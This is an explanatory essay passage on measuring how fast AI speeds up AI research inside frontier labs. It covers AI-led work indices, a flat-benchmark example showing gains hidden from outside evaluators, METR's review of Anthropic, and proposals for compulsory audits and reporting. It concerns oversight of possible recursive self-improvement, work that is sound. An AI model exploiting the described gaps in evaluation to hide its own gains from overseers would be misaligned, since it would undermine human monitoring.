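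A larger problem is that AI changes what work a company does, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out. Suppose people carry out 100 pieces of work, and Claude then adds 35 analyses that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude leads 35 of the 135 pieces, or 26 per cent, but it hasn't saved anyone any time. If instead Claude took over 26 per cent of the existing work and needed no supervision, people could finish about 1.35 times as much work in the same time. The index could have the same value in both cases.

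The headline figure also doesn't separate the routes. It probably includes infrastructure work, since *When AI builds itself* lists setting up infrastructure among the engineering needed for a frontier model. It probably also includes work on training data, because that work leaves the same kinds of internal record. But much chip design takes place at Anthropic's suppliers, and Anthropic's internal records can't show how much of that work AI leads.

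A single average could hide the change that matters most. If data work made up 23 per cent of the total, Claude could lead 80 per cent of that work and only 10 per cent of the rest, and the index would still be 26 per cent. Publishing separate figures for data, scaffolds and infrastructure would help more than making the average more precise.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how the company allocates its compute. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the AI-driven part. These figures help in judging the company's priorities, but they don't show how much compute generated training data or how much moved from customers to research.

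### A model whose score stays flat

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, and the model scores 70 per cent on a research suite. Three things then improve:

- In February, the company gives the model a new scaffold, in which it completes 84 per cent of the same tasks.
- In March, the model begins to write training data that will let its successor reach a given capability with a quarter less compute.
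- In May, the company installs new chips that give it 15 per cent more training compute for the same money.

When an outside evaluator retests the model in June, it scores 70 per cent again, because the suite uses the same weights, standard scaffold and compute budget. But the data and chips together give a gain of about 1.53 (1/0.75 × 1.15). Without counting the scaffold, that equals about 142 days of progress at threefold yearly growth, or 68 days at tenfold. The successor finishes training in August, and the company releases it in October.

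| Change | Earliest useful measurement | When it registers | When the unchanged suite registers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold, February | The suite rerun in the company's scaffold | Within days, if the evaluator has access | Never |
| Generated data, March | Compute record with a heading for data generation | April, if the record is monthly | August inside the company, October outside |
| New chips, May | Design records and purchase contracts | A year or more earlier | August inside the company, October outside |

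A capability test such as RSIBench-Data could have shown in January that the model was able to make useful data, but not that the company would use this ability. The compute record shows that use in April. If the company reports only quarterly and checking takes six weeks, an outside auditor learns about the change in mid-May, still five months before the successor's release.

Because a rise in data generation doesn't prove that the data is good, the auditor could have the company train two copies of a small model with equal compute, one on the old data and one on the new. This applies the logic of the swap test to data and could produce a result within weeks. The result might not hold at full scale, but a clear improvement would justify a closer look before August.

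Even after the successor appears, it is difficult to divide the credit among the changes that led to it. Suppose better data would make training 1.2 times as efficient on its own, a new training method would make it 1.1 times as efficient on its own, and both together make it 1.5 times as efficient. The data then contributes a factor of 1.2 if it is added first, but 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36, if it is added second. Both figures are correct, so a company should report the separate and combined effects where it has tested them. Recording whether AI or a person proposed each change would also be useful, although it would not show whether a person might have found the same improvement soon afterwards.

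### METR's review of Anthropic

A review by METR shows how much an outside organisation can learn from internal records. METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

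The increase was 1.9-fold on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone who saw only public models could still attribute the gains to a single jump with Claude Mythos. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

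METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so can't explain the acceleration. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. With that estimate and the 1.9-fold figure, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model put their own productivity gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into them.

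The estimate of doubled progress has two weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much AI has improved more generally. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. The baseline matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two years of progress in one, measured against the pace from 2018 to 2024. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company appears to have crossed it already, but METR's main comparison uses a different period.

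Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

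That is a good reason not to publish a method for making training data, but a weaker reason to withhold the size of the resulting gain or to keep the details from an auditor bound to secrecy. Industry totals offer companies less protection than they seem to, because there are so few frontier developers. If only two companies contribute to an average, each can work out the other's figure.

Because of the redactions, the public has an estimate of the total acceleration but little idea of how much came from data, scaffolds or algorithms. The total may be enough to raise an alarm, but judging how long the acceleration can last requires that breakdown, since some routes run into limits much sooner than others. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several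 times during the review.

Self-reporting would not have been an adequate substitute. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Proposals for outside access

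METR's review depended on an invitation. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Involving several organisations would help, because researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. But these arrangements are voluntary, so they cover only companies that agree to them.

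In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) propose that governments consider making such access compulsory. The group includes Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. They find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. California's law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but it doesn't require figures that can be compared from year to year.

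They propose standardised reporting to governments and outside auditors, and public money for independent measurement. Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, which would help to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. They would also report what fraction of research contributions AI produces and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. The reports would also cover who oversees the systems, how the systems influence important research decisions, and any incidents.

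Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest independent evaluations before a company uses a new model internally. In the flat-score example, outsiders could then test the successor in August instead of October. Auditors or supervisors could also work inside companies permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. A permanent auditor could notice a new scaffold or data pipeline the week it came into use.

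The strictest rules would apply to companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. If regulators set that threshold by scores on research task suites, a company with average scores but an exceptional data pipeline or a sudden increase in compute might escape close inspection. Adding compute and spending to the criteria would make this less likely.

The proposals concentrate on software, where feedback is fastest. That makes sense for early warning, but reporting rules that apply only to AI developers would miss much of the chip route, since companies such as AMD and Synopsys hold many of the relevant records. Chip designers could report each year how much design time AI saved and how much it improved their circuits. Annual reports would usually come out before the chips were in use, because the wait between design and use is long.
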